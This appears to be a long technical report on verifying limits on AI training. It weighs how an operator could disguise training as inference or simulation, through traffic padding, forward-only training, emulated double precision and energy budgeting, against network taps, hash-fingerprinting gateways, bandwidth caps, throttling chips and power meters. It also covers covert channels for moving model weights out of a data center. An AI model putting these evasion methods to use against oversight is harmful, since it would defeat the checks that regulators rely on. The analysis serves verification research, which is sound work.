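When copies of the 70-billion-parameter model exchange their 140 gigabytes of gradients, each copy sends almost twice that much data. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for a widely used method of summing the gradients. With d copies, each sends 2(d − 1)/d times the size of the gradients at every step. The 2,000 H100s of the earlier example could hold 125 copies on 16 chips each, so each copy would send about 278 gigabytes in every two-second step, an average of 69 gigabits a second (Gb/s) per chip.

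Training traffic is very regular. Li and colleagues recorded one chip during the training of a 145-billion-parameter model and found that it alternated between sending data and computing in blocks of constant length. They could also calculate the volume on each link, without running anything, from the model's design and how the operator had divided it across chips. Most of the volume came from splitting single layers across several chips, and that traffic usually stays inside a server. Gradients make up most of the traffic that reaches the data center's network. *MonkeyTree* (2026) reports that gradient traffic is 7.5 and 29.4 times the traffic between successive groups of layers for two common model designs.

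Inference sends very little data out of the building. Chat services usually send each token separately in a wrapper of formatting, which raises the size from the few bytes per token given earlier to about 250. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that 256 chips generating 385,000 tokens a second would send 0.77 Gb/s to users. At that rate, the chips would take 24 minutes to send as many bytes as one set of gradients contains.

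Inference traffic can be much heavier inside the building. Many services read prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another, so the first group has to send its cache to the second. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports about 60 Gb/s from eight chips reading prompts of 32,000 tokens with a conventional model. Newer model designs with smaller caches need far less bandwidth. For one such model with a trillion parameters, the paper gives a calculated rate of 13 Gb/s from 32 chips to another cluster.

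| Traffic | Usual route | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|
| gradients, 70-billion-parameter model | between servers | 69 Gb/s |
| caches, conventional model | between servers | 7.5 Gb/s |
| caches, newer model design | between sites | 0.4 Gb/s |
| answers to users | building's edge | 0.003 Gb/s |

The ratios are rough because the four rows describe different models. Gradients are more than 20,000 times as large as answers, but only nine times as large as the caches of a conventional model. A verifier monitoring traffic inside the building therefore has to rely more on its timing than on its volume.

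Ordinary network equipment gives a poor picture of the rhythm of network traffic. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, notes that readings taken once a minute smooth out bursts shorter than a second. The cluster's switches also counted the bytes of all jobs together, so the researchers could not attribute traffic to a single job.

### What padding would add to a run

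Padding changes neither the gradients nor the batches, so it should not affect how well the model learns. How much it reduces throughput depends on whether the filler takes bandwidth from useful data.

Padding hardly delays real data on a link with spare capacity. If each chip in the example has a 400 Gb/s link, the gradients use about 17 percent of it on average. An operator who filled the rest would send almost five times as much filler as real data, but no gradient would have to wait if the network always sent real data first. The filler would still slow the calculations, because the usual communication software on NVIDIA chips runs on the same cores. *HOCCL* (2026) finds that even traffic sent during computation slows the computation noticeably.

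Spare network capacity is more common in inference than in training. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) calculates that memory limits both phases of inference well before the network does. Training often comes much closer to the network limit. In production jobs on 384 to 1,664 chips, Li and colleagues found that the maximum share of each step spent on communication ranged from 20 to 55 percent, depending on the model.

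Suppose communication takes a share q of the step, none of it overlaps with computation, and filler multiplies the traffic on a full link by k. The slowdown is then

c = q × (k − 1)

If filler doubles the traffic, c is 20 percent at the low end of that range and 55 percent at the high end, so the 29-day run would take 35 to 45 days. Overlap would reduce the slowdown, because the chips would send some of the extra traffic while computing.

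An operator could also avoid the extra bytes by sending the gradients slowly and evenly, but the exchange would take longer. At full speed, the exchange in the example takes about 0.35 seconds of each two-second step. At a constant rate equal to the previous average over the whole step, it would take two seconds. If the chips had to wait for the exchange to finish, each step would last 3.65 seconds and the 29-day run would take 53 days.

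These figures are calculations, and the closest measurements come from web privacy research, which studies whether an eavesdropper can tell which website someone is visiting from the size and timing of encrypted packets. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) reports that sending data at a constant rate more than doubles the bandwidth needed, and calls this impractical. Lighter defenses need less bandwidth, but recent classifiers can still identify the site with over 90 percent accuracy.

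The analogy is loose. Extra bandwidth slows page loading for a web user but has very little effect on a cluster with idle links, so the 100 percent figure is almost no help in estimating how much padding would slow a training run. The result for light padding probably carries over better, since a classifier trained on padded examples would have the same advantage against an AI operator. Making all websites look alike is enough for a web user, but the operator needs its traffic to look like inference, which doesn't run at a constant rate day and night.

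### Traffic at the building's edge

Padding can only add traffic, so it helps least where the claimed workload would send little. If two sites train the 70-billion-parameter model together and send each other one set of summed gradients every two seconds, the traffic is 560 Gb/s in each direction. Cankaya estimates that 2,000 chips serving users would send about 6 Gb/s. To pass the difference off as answers to users, the operator would have to claim that each chip produces 140,000 tokens a second, when about 1,500 is realistic.

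This argument is weaker for a company that moves caches between sites. At the rate Moonshot and Tsinghua calculate, 2,000 chips that only read prompts would send about 810 Gb/s to other buildings, more than the gradient traffic in the example. Large flows at a site's edge were a clear warning sign while services ran both phases of inference in one place, but the new model designs are removing the reason to keep them together.

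Traffic volume is also a poor way to detect training that communicates rarely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a model of 405 billion parameters trained on groups of 128 chips. With ordinary methods, each group sends 131 gigabytes of gradients a second. As a rough allowance for better methods, the report then assumes that exchanges become a hundred times smaller and a hundred times less frequent, which reduces the traffic to 13.1 megabytes a second. Cankaya estimates that 128 chips serving users send about 48 megabytes a second. A verifier who only counted bytes would therefore see nothing unusual in such a training run, even without filler.

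*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes capping the link's bandwidth instead of monitoring its traffic. Chips within a group of 128 could communicate freely, but each group's connection to the outside would be limited to one megabit a second in each direction. Inspectors and cameras could check this limit without seeing any code. Filler would not help evade the cap because it would take up capacity that the gradients need. Even the low-communication method above would need about 105 times the permitted rate.

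The cap would burden honest operators, though. Loading the 405-billion-parameter model through it would take 75 days, so the proposal includes a switch that occasionally restores full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. The group's answers would fit under the cap only if the operator added their formatting outside the group. Images and video might not fit, and caches sent to another group would not.

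### What network taps would cost

Cankaya, who works on verification at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that taps at the building's edge are cheap enough to install everywhere. The estimate starts from 600 Gb/s for 200,000 chips and multiplies it by 100 to allow for traffic other than answers. About 150 processors and 300 optical transceivers could handle that traffic. They would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 percent of the data center's $9.3 billion value.

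A tap can only sample the traffic between chips. Cankaya's design puts an optical splitter on every link between units of 256 chips. The splitter diverts 5 to 10 percent of the light without delaying the rest, and a selector connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. Recording 0.01 percent of what the links can carry would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2 percent of the unit's price.

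Even a sample that small gives many chances to detect a training run. In the 92-day run on 2,000 H100s, it would contain an average of about 28 megabytes of each copy's gradients per step, over 3.75 million steps (15 trillion tokens in batches of four million). Filler does not reduce that amount, because the recorder records a link for the same share of the time whatever the link carries.

| Location of the taps | What they record | Estimated cost, share of the data center |
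|---|---|---|
| building's edge | all traffic | under 0.01% |
| links to storage | fingerprints of all traffic | 0.3–0.5% |
| optical links between chips | random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

The estimates cover only parts, not the guards, cameras and enclosures that keep an operator from routing data around the taps. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) puts the materials for such protection at under one percent of the cluster's cost. The protection is meant to limit hidden signals to a total of a few kilobits a second, not to block them all. At five kilobits a second, moving the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take over three years, even at one byte per parameter.

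### Why filler does not pass a content check

So far, the verifier has judged traffic by its pattern, which is what padding changes. Taps also make it possible to check the content. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway through which everything entering or leaving the building must pass. The check has four steps:

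1. The gateway computes a hash of each piece of traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes, and nobody can feasibly construct other data to match it.
2. The verifier receives the hashes and the times, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator must put the matching data into a sealed computing facility.
4. The facility runs the declared work again and reports only whether that work explains the data.

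Filler cannot hide gradients that an operator sends as part of supposed inference, because the hash commits the operator to the exact bytes it sent. The operator can hand over either the gradients, which no declared inference job will reproduce, or other data, which will not match the hash. Random filler cannot be reproduced either, because no declared job produced it. An agreement could still allow honest operators to pad their links by fixing the content of the filler, for instance as zeros.

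Undeclared filler makes detection more likely because it raises the share of recorded pieces that have no honest explanation. If that share is one percent, checking 300 pieces at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unexplained piece. Genuine inference traffic lowers the share. Ten times as much of it would reduce the share to about 0.1 percent, and the verifier would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance of detection. The extra work is modest if the checks run automatically.

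The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the operator can't control their timing and nobody can send signals by varying the gaps between them. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to delay traffic by 10 to 100 milliseconds. Users would barely notice, but the same delay would be too long for the links between chips, where taps can only be used to observe traffic.

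A failed match does not prove cheating. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a stray bit error or a fault in the checking software would produce the same result, and that treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck an agreement. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

### What the check can miss

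Fingerprints at the edge are meant to keep the result of training from leaving the building unnoticed, but they do not prevent the training itself. An operator could avoid moving the new model's weights by serving it from the same building, but its answers would still cross the gateway, and the declared model would not reproduce them.

That comparison is not yet exact. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt, depending on the hardware and on which requests it processes together, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations. An operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity at 0.1 bits per token. Across the output of 200,000 chips, that comes to 40 megabits a second in the worst case, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. They regard this as the largest remaining gap, and expect it to shrink as developers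 make inference exactly repeatable. DeepSeek has already published software for this.

None of these systems has been tried in a working data center. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their gateway in software at about 39 megabits a second, but a typical edge link carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed, and stock exchanges already use similar taps, so the edge is probably the easier part. Taps inside the building would take longer. Cankaya's design would need about 390,000 optical selectors for the 100 million H100-equivalents expected worldwide by 2027, and manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023.

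Even a full set of optical taps would miss some traffic, because the fastest links inside a rack are copper and a splitter works only on light. Cankaya expects that copper taps would need cooperation from chip or switch makers and at least a year before production could begin. Google links more than 9,000 of its own AI chips into a single pod, using optics that are also hard to tap. A frontier training run could take place entirely within such a pod, without its gradients crossing a tap.

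## Limiting training to the operations of permitted work

Most of the disguises described so far change the timing of training, its batches or what runs beside it, but not its arithmetic. An operator could also restrict training to the operations used in the permitted work. A run declared as a simulation would use the number formats of a simulation, and a run declared as inference would use only forward passes. In either case, the operator would give up something that makes training fast.

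### What training loses in scientific number formats

An AI chip's speed depends heavily on the number format. Kimpson and colleagues list the A100's peak rates as 19.5 trillion operations a second in plain 32-bit arithmetic, 312 trillion in 16-bit and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. The two higher rates come from tensor cores, units that only multiply small matrices. Going by peak rates, training in plain 32-bit arithmetic would take 16 times as long as in 16-bit, and the 29-day run would take 463 days.

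The real multiplier would probably be lower. Undisguised training reaches only about 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, or 125 trillion operations a second on an A100, because the chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Waiting takes up a smaller share of the time when the arithmetic is slow. An operator who somehow got the full 19.5 trillion operations a second would have a multiplier of 6.4 and finish in 185 days, which is still longer than the 137 days Rahman calculates as the longest run worth starting at recent rates of progress.

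A rule that permits "32-bit work" would not force this loss on the operator, because the A100 also has a format called TF32, which takes 32-bit numbers but rounds them before multiplying them on the tensor cores. Its peak is 156 trillion operations per second, half the 16-bit rate, so the multiplier would be about two at most.

Many simulations use 64-bit numbers, known as double precision or FP64, and the gap is wider for these. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) compare the manufacturers' peak rates for three current chips with the speeds they measured when multiplying large matrices. The table gives rates in trillions of operations a second. Its last column is the time 10,000 chips would need for 10²⁵ operations at the measured double-precision speed.

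| Chip | FP64, data sheet | 8-bit, data sheet | Ratio | FP64, measured | 10²⁵ operations in FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 5,000 | 64 | 69 | 167 days |
| NVIDIA B200 | 40 | 4,500 | 113 | 36 | 318 days |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1.3 | 10,000 | 7,700 | 1.1 | 29 years |

The B300's 8-bit figure probably includes a speed-up that works only when half the numbers are zero, so its true ratio may be nearer 3,800. The times in the last column are minimums, because real training does more than multiply matrices, and 64-bit numbers take up four times as much memory and network capacity as 16-bit ones. The ratio alone would mislead a verifier, because the MI355X has a ratio of 64, yet its double-precision units are fast enough that the 29-day run would take only about six times as long.

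Newer AI chips are slow at double-precision arithmetic. Świrydowicz and colleagues quote 33 trillion double-precision operations a second for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin and 5 trillion for AMD's MI455X. Scientists have less and less reason to choose such chips for double-precision work, so a large simulation declared on them should prompt questions. But many scientific programs are limited by memory speed and would lose little. Of the 131 program parts that Świrydowicz and colleagues measured, about 50 would become limited by arithmetic on Vera Rubin, and about 100 on the MI455X.

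### Scientific programs that use AI arithmetic

The difference in number formats separates training from simulation only if simulations stay off the tensor cores, and some no longer do. Programmers can now use a method called the Ozaki scheme to compute a double-precision matrix product from many low-precision ones. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) calls the scheme's adaptation to NVIDIA's tensor cores a major milestone. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) showed that the scheme can run on 8-bit floating-point units, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extended it to 4-bit units.

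The newer version of the scheme scales the matrix entries to whole numbers, divides each by several fixed numbers, usually 10 to 16 of them, and keeps only the remainders, which are small enough for low-precision units. The chip multiplies the matrices of remainders separately for each divisor, then reconstructs the full product from the results. For example, dividing 17 by 7, 8 and 9 leaves remainders of 3, 1 and 8, and dividing 23 by them leaves 2, 7 and 5. Multiplying each pair of remainders and dividing by the same three numbers leaves 6, 7 and 4. The only whole number below 504 with those remainders is 391, which is 17 × 23.

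For large matrices, Świrydowicz and colleagues measured speed-ups over native double precision of up to 2.9 times on the MI355X, 4.9 times on the B200 and 80 times on the GB300, which combines the B300 with another processor. A scientist whose program mostly multiplies large matrices therefore has good reason to use the tensor cores heavily for 8-bit arithmetic, as training does. An operator who declared such a program could train in the usual formats without the format slowing the training.

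How much this matters depends on how common such programs are. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that they make up under 10 percent of scientific computing, and found that only one of their eleven test programs depends mainly on large matrix products. These researchers all work for AMD, which sells chips with fast double precision, and they recommend investing in such chips. They also cite a series of papers by Matsuoka arguing that 8-bit emulation can replace native double precision across scientific computing. If Matsuoka is right, the format gap will be of little use for distinguishing any kind of simulation from training.

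Emulation has one advantage for a verifier. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied the same matrices on AMD and NVIDIA chips, and each version of the emulation gave identical results on all of them, while native double precision results differed slightly between chips. A verifier who re-runs declared work could therefore require an exact match for the emulated products.

Other scientific programs also train neural networks. *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (2026) covers simulations in which neural networks replace part of the physics. To train them, the program runs the simulation forward and then propagates errors back through the whole trajectory. A detector that flagged this work as training would be correct, but the operator would not be building a language model. The rule would have to specify whether such runs count towards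 the limit and, if so, whether the simulation's own operations are included.

### Whether the difference shows from outside

A verifier benefits from the format gap only if it can tell which format the chips are using. None of the nine counters Rahman and Tajdari used measures this. They note that another set of NVIDIA counters includes tensor-core activity, which would expose tensor-core use in a run declared to use only the ordinary arithmetic units. Measuring this activity would not help if the declared work was emulated double precision, which also uses the tensor cores.

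Arithmetic intensity is a poor substitute, since 101 of the 286 configurations in the static test described earlier fell within the range of training. Image-recognition networks fell in the range when processing large batches, and language models processing prompts in 32-bit arithmetic matched training almost exactly. Changing the number format shifted the intensity without changing the task. Rahman and Tajdari chose difficult cases, and all 286 were neural networks, so the test doesn't show how often scientific programs fall in the range.

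Changes over time were more informative. Rahman and Tajdari made training imitate either a fast Fourier transform, a common scientific calculation, or cryptocurrency mining. A detector trained only on undisguised work caught these imitations 18 to 27 percent of the time. After training on other disguises, but not these, it caught them 99.1 percent of the time. The result covers only two versions of the disguise, run on single chips. Rahman and Tajdari did not measure how much the imitations slowed training, so the result cannot be compared with the multipliers above.

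### Training without a backward pass

A run declared as inference would similarly have to train the model without a backward pass. Researchers have studied this kind of training for years, but for other reasons, mainly to save memory and to train models whose gradients they cannot compute.

A zeroth-order method shifts all the weights w slightly in a random direction v, runs a forward pass, then shifts them the opposite way and runs another. The difference between the two losses gives the slope in that direction:

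slope ≈ [loss(w + εv) − loss(w − εv)] / (2ε)

Here ε is the size of the shift. The method then moves the weights along v in proportion to the slope, towards lower loss. Evolution strategies work similarly but try a population of random changes, score each one, and move the weights by an average in which changes with better scores count more.

Both methods yield much less information per pass than ordinary training. A backward pass gives the slope for every parameter at once, whereas a pair of forward passes gives the slope along only one random direction. With billions of parameters, that single slope is a very noisy basis for an update. Averaging over more directions reduces the noise but takes more computation.

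In 2023, a method called MeZO made the approach popular for fine-tuning because it used up to 12 times less memory than ordinary training while staying within 5 percent of its accuracy. Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) object in *Memory Savings at What Cost?* that such comparisons left out a standard way to save memory in ordinary training, recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. They used ordinary training with recomputation as their baseline and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to sort news articles into four topics. They also tested forward-mode differentiation, which calculates the exact slope in one direction during the forward pass.

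| Method | Computation until training levelled off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training with recomputation | 1 | 94.2% |
| forward-mode, one direction per step | 3.2 | 80.5% |
| zeroth-order, one direction per step | 3.8 | 73.6% |
| zeroth-order, averaged over many steps | 33 | 85.8% |
| zeroth-order, ten directions per step | 37 | 86.7% |
| forward-mode, ten directions per step | 64 | 86.2% |

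A zeroth-order step needed two thirds of the computation of an ordinary one, but training took 5.8 times as many steps, which gives the multiplier of 3.8. That figure understates the overhead as defined here, because no alternative reached the accuracy of ordinary training. The conditions also favoured the alternatives, since Panchal and colleagues trained only a very small LoRA addition, and the gap in accuracy widened when they trained more parameters or larger models.

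*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurement for training a model from scratch. The researchers trained a small language model with populations of up to 1,048,576 random changes per step. Training with the largest population took about 180 times as many chip-hours as ordinary training and reached a slightly lower loss, 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58.

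The two runs used different model designs and ended at different losses, so the factor of 180 does not isolate the overhead of evolution strategies. A smaller population might have matched the ordinary run with less computation. But the ordinary run used a basic optimizer that developers of large language models seldom choose, and a better one would have made the comparison less favourable to evolution strategies. Nobody has shown how the factor changes at frontier scale.

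If it did apply there, the 29-day run would take 14 years. An operator who stopped after 29 days would have a model about as good as one from an undisguised run of 5.6 × 10²² operations, well under the limit of 10²⁴ in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. None of the disguises in the earlier table of published overheads weakened the model that much.

### Where forward-only training costs little

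The overhead nearly disappears when evolution strategies replace reinforcement learning in fine-tuning. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of models with billions of parameters, and report better results than established reinforcement learning methods on several measures. Sarkar and colleagues compared their own version of evolution strategies with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, on an arithmetic puzzle. With the same hardware and time, their method reached 35 percent accuracy and GRPO 23 percent. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and a recurrent design that suits their method, but they report similar performance to GRPO on ordinary Transformer models. By August 2026, *Beyond the Best Guess* had cited a series of follow-up studies and described evolution strategies as an attractive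 alternative to reinforcement learning.

These results seem to contradict Panchal and colleagues, who call the use of zeroth-order methods on language models misguided. The findings probably differ because a backward pass can extract more information from some tasks than from others. When a model learns from text or labelled examples, every example has a known right answer, and the backward pass turns the error into a precise correction for each weight. In reinforcement learning, each attempt may yield only about one bit of information, so a backward pass can extract little more than a random trial can.

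Forward-only training also removes several of the signals that monitors look for. Rahman and Tajdari assume a backward pass when they argue that no schedule can hide the energy use of training. Sarkar and colleagues' method processes text at up to 91 percent of the speed of pure inference, and its chips exchange a single score per trial instead of the gradients exchanged in ordinary training. A verifier would still see a lot of computation, but most of it would be forward passes.

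No one appears to have published a detection rate for forward-only training. The content check from the previous section might still work, but only if the verifier checks the text these trials generate, and that text may never leave the building.

A rule that counts operations is harder to evade with forward-only training, provided it counts the operations the chips actually perform. The usual estimate of 6N operations per token, for a model with N parameters, assumes one forward and one backward pass. Forward-only training may run the same text through the model thousands of times, so this estimate would be far too low.

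### Reinforcement learning is partly inference

Ordinary reinforcement learning includes inference even when no one is disguising the training. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes good answers more likely. Generating the answers is the same computation as serving users.

Generation's share of the run depends on how many of the answers the operator trains on. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it about 6N, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations if every answer is used. It takes a larger share of the time because memory speed limits how fast the chips can generate tokens. Assuming the chips reach 10 percent of their peak speed while generating and 40 percent while training, generation takes 57 percent of the time. If the operator trains on only one answer in ten,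 generation takes 77 percent of the operations and, under the same assumptions, 93 percent of the time.

An operator may also put the two stages on separate groups of chips for efficiency. A detector that labels the first group's work as inference is then right about what those chips compute, even though their output is used for training. A company might also generate and score answers, keep the best ones and train on them months later. Whether the first job was training would then depend on what the company did with the text afterwards, which no measurement taken during the job can show.

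The draft by Scher and colleagues counts reinforcement learning as training, but a verifier applying it must also know which operations to count. In the example with one answer in ten, counting generation as well as the training steps makes the total 4.3 times as large. An operator who counted only the training steps could report a total below the limit while exceeding it, without disguising the work or incurring any overhead.

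The published detection rates are of little use here. Rahman and Tajdari's undisguised training runs included supervised training, training spread over several chips, and LoRA, but had no category for reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only fine-tuning and inference. A verifier would need new tests on both stages and would probably have to ask operators to declare what their generated text is for.

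### Chips that slow chosen workloads

Chip designers could build the slowdown into the hardware instead of relying on the speed an operator happens to lose when disguising training. Export rules already limit the total performance and bandwidth of chips, and *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) studies designs that stay within such limits. A fixed limit also slows permitted work, so some newer proposals let the chip apply a limit only when needed.

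*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that need a digital licence to run at full speed. Without a valid licence, a chip could limit some operations and not others. The licence could cover a certain amount of time, energy, arithmetic or data movement, and measuring several of these at once would make tampering harder.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) simulates an A100 with adjustable limits on its memory system, intended to restrain a dangerous AI model while it runs. Cutting the capacity of the L2 cache, a shared on-chip memory, to an eighth slowed the matrix multiplications of prompt reading by up to 80 percent but hardly affected token generation. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed token generation by 80 percent, with little effect on prompt reading.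 The limits would require only very small additions to the chip.

Like prompt reading, training multiplies large matrices and reuses the data, so a smaller cache would probably slow it too. But the experiments Ma and colleagues describe cover only inference, and training might respond differently. If training lost 80 percent of its speed, it would take five times as long, and the 29-day run would take 145 days. The smaller cache would also slow legitimate prompt reading fivefold, so a verifier could not leave the limit on permanently at an AI service.

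Rahman and Tajdari suggest combining their detector with hardware of this kind, so that the chip slows down automatically when the detector finds training. At their false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, a chip doing only permitted work would be slowed for about 44 minutes a day. If the limit always cut the chip's speed by 80 percent, the operator would lose about 2.4 percent of the chip's output.

Undisguised training would be slowed far more. At the 98.9 percent detection rate for familiar work, the 29-day run would take about 139 days. At the 43 percent rate for the hardest unfamiliar disguise, it would take only 44 days, plus whatever the disguise itself added. Automatic slowing would therefore impose a large overhead only on training that the detector already recognizes well. The design by Ma and colleagues also works only if the operator cannot alter the circuits or block the signal that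 switches them on.

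## How much hidden computation an energy reading leaves open

An operator who trains with a backward pass must use energy on it, and Rahman and Tajdari base a general argument on this. Training takes three times as many operations per token as inference, so they reason that it also uses three times as much energy. The operator can shift this energy around or train less, but cannot avoid it without giving up the weight updates.

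The factor of three is reasonable if the chip, the model and the batch size are the same. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of small AI processors, derives it for both arithmetic and memory traffic. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) rejects the rule that three inference tokens take as much computation as one training token, and energy measurements show how far real inference can depart from it.

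### Why a token has no fixed energy cost

Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, ran a one-billion-parameter model on an H200 in batches of 16 prompts of about 4,000 tokens each. The chip used 7.46 joules per generated token when answers were 10 tokens long, but 0.72 joules when they were 512 tokens long, because longer answers spread the energy used to read the prompt over more tokens.

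Counting the prompt's tokens as well does not help, because the energy per token then rises with longer answers, from about 0.018 to 0.080 joules. Generating a token takes far more energy than reading one. By these figures, each additional generated token used about 0.59 joules. If training on a token took three times as much energy as reading it, or 0.054 joules, an operator could train on about 11 tokens for the energy of generating one. Larger batches would narrow the gap, but in this example training uses less energy per token than generation, contrary to the three-times argument.

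A verifier who knew the details of the service could predict its energy use quite well. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (Niu, Sencer et al., 2026) estimates the energy per generated token from the batch size, the length of the text so far and the time taken. Its estimates were within 3.73 percent of measurements on settings not used for fitting. However, the formula required a separate fit for each combination of model, chip and software, and a verifier would depend on the operator for most of the inputs.

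Running time cannot replace these details. In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared A100 runs whose durations matched to within 10 percent and found that their energy use differed by up to a factor of 6.6.

The three-times argument therefore limits an operator only if the verifier knows how much declared work ran and how much energy each operation used. Otherwise, an operator who trained on a million tokens could attribute the energy to processing three million prompt tokens, or to fewer tokens that each used more energy. Baker and colleagues see no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from sensor readings, since chips can run from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of their peak. They suggest that a reading may yield only a "menu of options", with a different number of operations for each kind of work the chip might have done.

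### Two caps on hidden work

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues quantify this uncertainty with the hidden-compute bound β. They assume the meter is trustworthy and the declared work ran. The verifier raises an alarm only if the total energy exceeds the most an honest run of the declared work could have used.

A chip's power can be modeled as the energy per operation times the number of operations per second, plus background power that the chip draws regardless of how much it computes. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being computed on, where in memory they are stored, and the supply voltage. The operator controls all four of these factors, which a power meter doesn't show.

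The energy cap comes from the range of possible costs. Suppose a declared operation can cost anything between r_low and r_high. The verifier must accept a reading based on r_high, because an honest run might cost that much. If the work actually cost r_low, the difference is available for hidden work, as is any energy saved on background power:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + uncertainty in background energy] / energy per hidden operation

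Hidden work also needs time on the chip, which gives the capacity cap. If the declared work uses a share h of the chip's peak capacity, it leaves at most 1 − h of the time. Let γ be the chip's peak speed in the hidden work's number format divided by its peak speed in the declared work's format. The hidden work is then at most γ(1 − h) times the chip's peak capacity in the declared format.

More declared work raises the energy cap on hidden work, because it provides more cover, but lowers the capacity cap. The most hidden work is possible where the two caps meet. Since the operator chooses the amount of declared work, h, the verifier has to assume it is set at that point.

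### What the measurements give

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on an A100. For the declared work, they multiplied matrices in 60 combinations of number format, memory arrangement and kind of values. The format had the largest effect, changing the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, so the bound assumes that the verifier has confirmed the declared format. Within 16-bit arithmetic, the kind of values accounted for almost all of the variation in energy, which ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

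Other measurements make it unlikely that this effect is peculiar to one laboratory's equipment. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that an A100's power varied by up to 67 percent when they changed only the values in a matrix multiplication. Gregersen and colleagues (2024), cited in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), found changes approaching 40 percent on an A100 and repeated some of the tests on three other NVIDIA chips.

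To measure background power, Kimpson and colleagues took 25 readings of a chip doing no declared work, in several states between cold and just after heavy use. The readings ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. Allowing 5 percent for meter error widened the gap between the lowest and highest values to 41.2 watts.

The energy used by hidden work was measured by adding increasing amounts of computation to otherwise identical ten-second windows and recording how much the total energy rose. The least energy-intensive kind, 8-bit arithmetic, added at least 0.51 picojoules per operation, at 95 percent confidence. The estimate uses this increase instead of the average energy per operation because the average includes power that the chip would draw even without the hidden work.

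The A100's 16-bit peak is 312 trillion operations a second, and its 8-bit peak is twice that, so γ is 2. The two caps are then:

energy cap = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 2.14h + 0.26

capacity cap = 2 × (1 − h)

The energy cap and the capacity cap on hidden work meet at h = 0.42, where declared work fills 42 percent of the time and β is 1.16. β can exceed 1 because it is measured against 16-bit capacity, and 8-bit work runs twice as fast. Hidden 8-bit work in the other 58 percent of the time therefore equals the 16-bit capacity of 1.16 machines. The limit is lower on either side of that point, falling to 0.47 of a machine at h = 0.1 because of the energy cap and to 0.2 at h = 0.9 because of the capacity cap.

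The formula may overestimate how much undeclared work a chip can do, because it assumes the value most favorable to the operator for every quantity at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested how much undeclared work could pass the energy check on a real A100. They reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity, at a level of declared use where the formula allows 0.72. Under their assumptions, the true maximum lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Using the speeds their own programs reached instead of the published peak speeds lowers the upper bound to 0.91.

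Hidden training would probably not use low-energy 8-bit arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues argue that pretraining with 8-bit integers is not a practical way to build a frontier model, and they calculate that β falls to 0.66 if the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers. Their argument is weaker for chips newer than the A100, because these also have 8-bit floating-point units, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

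### Why the true figure could be higher

The researchers could not set the chip's clock speed, which hardly changed during the tests of declared work. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy per operation. From published figures, the researchers estimate that an operator could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5 by changing the clock speed. The 1.16 figure does not include this effect, so it is an upper bound only for chips running at about the speed in the tests.

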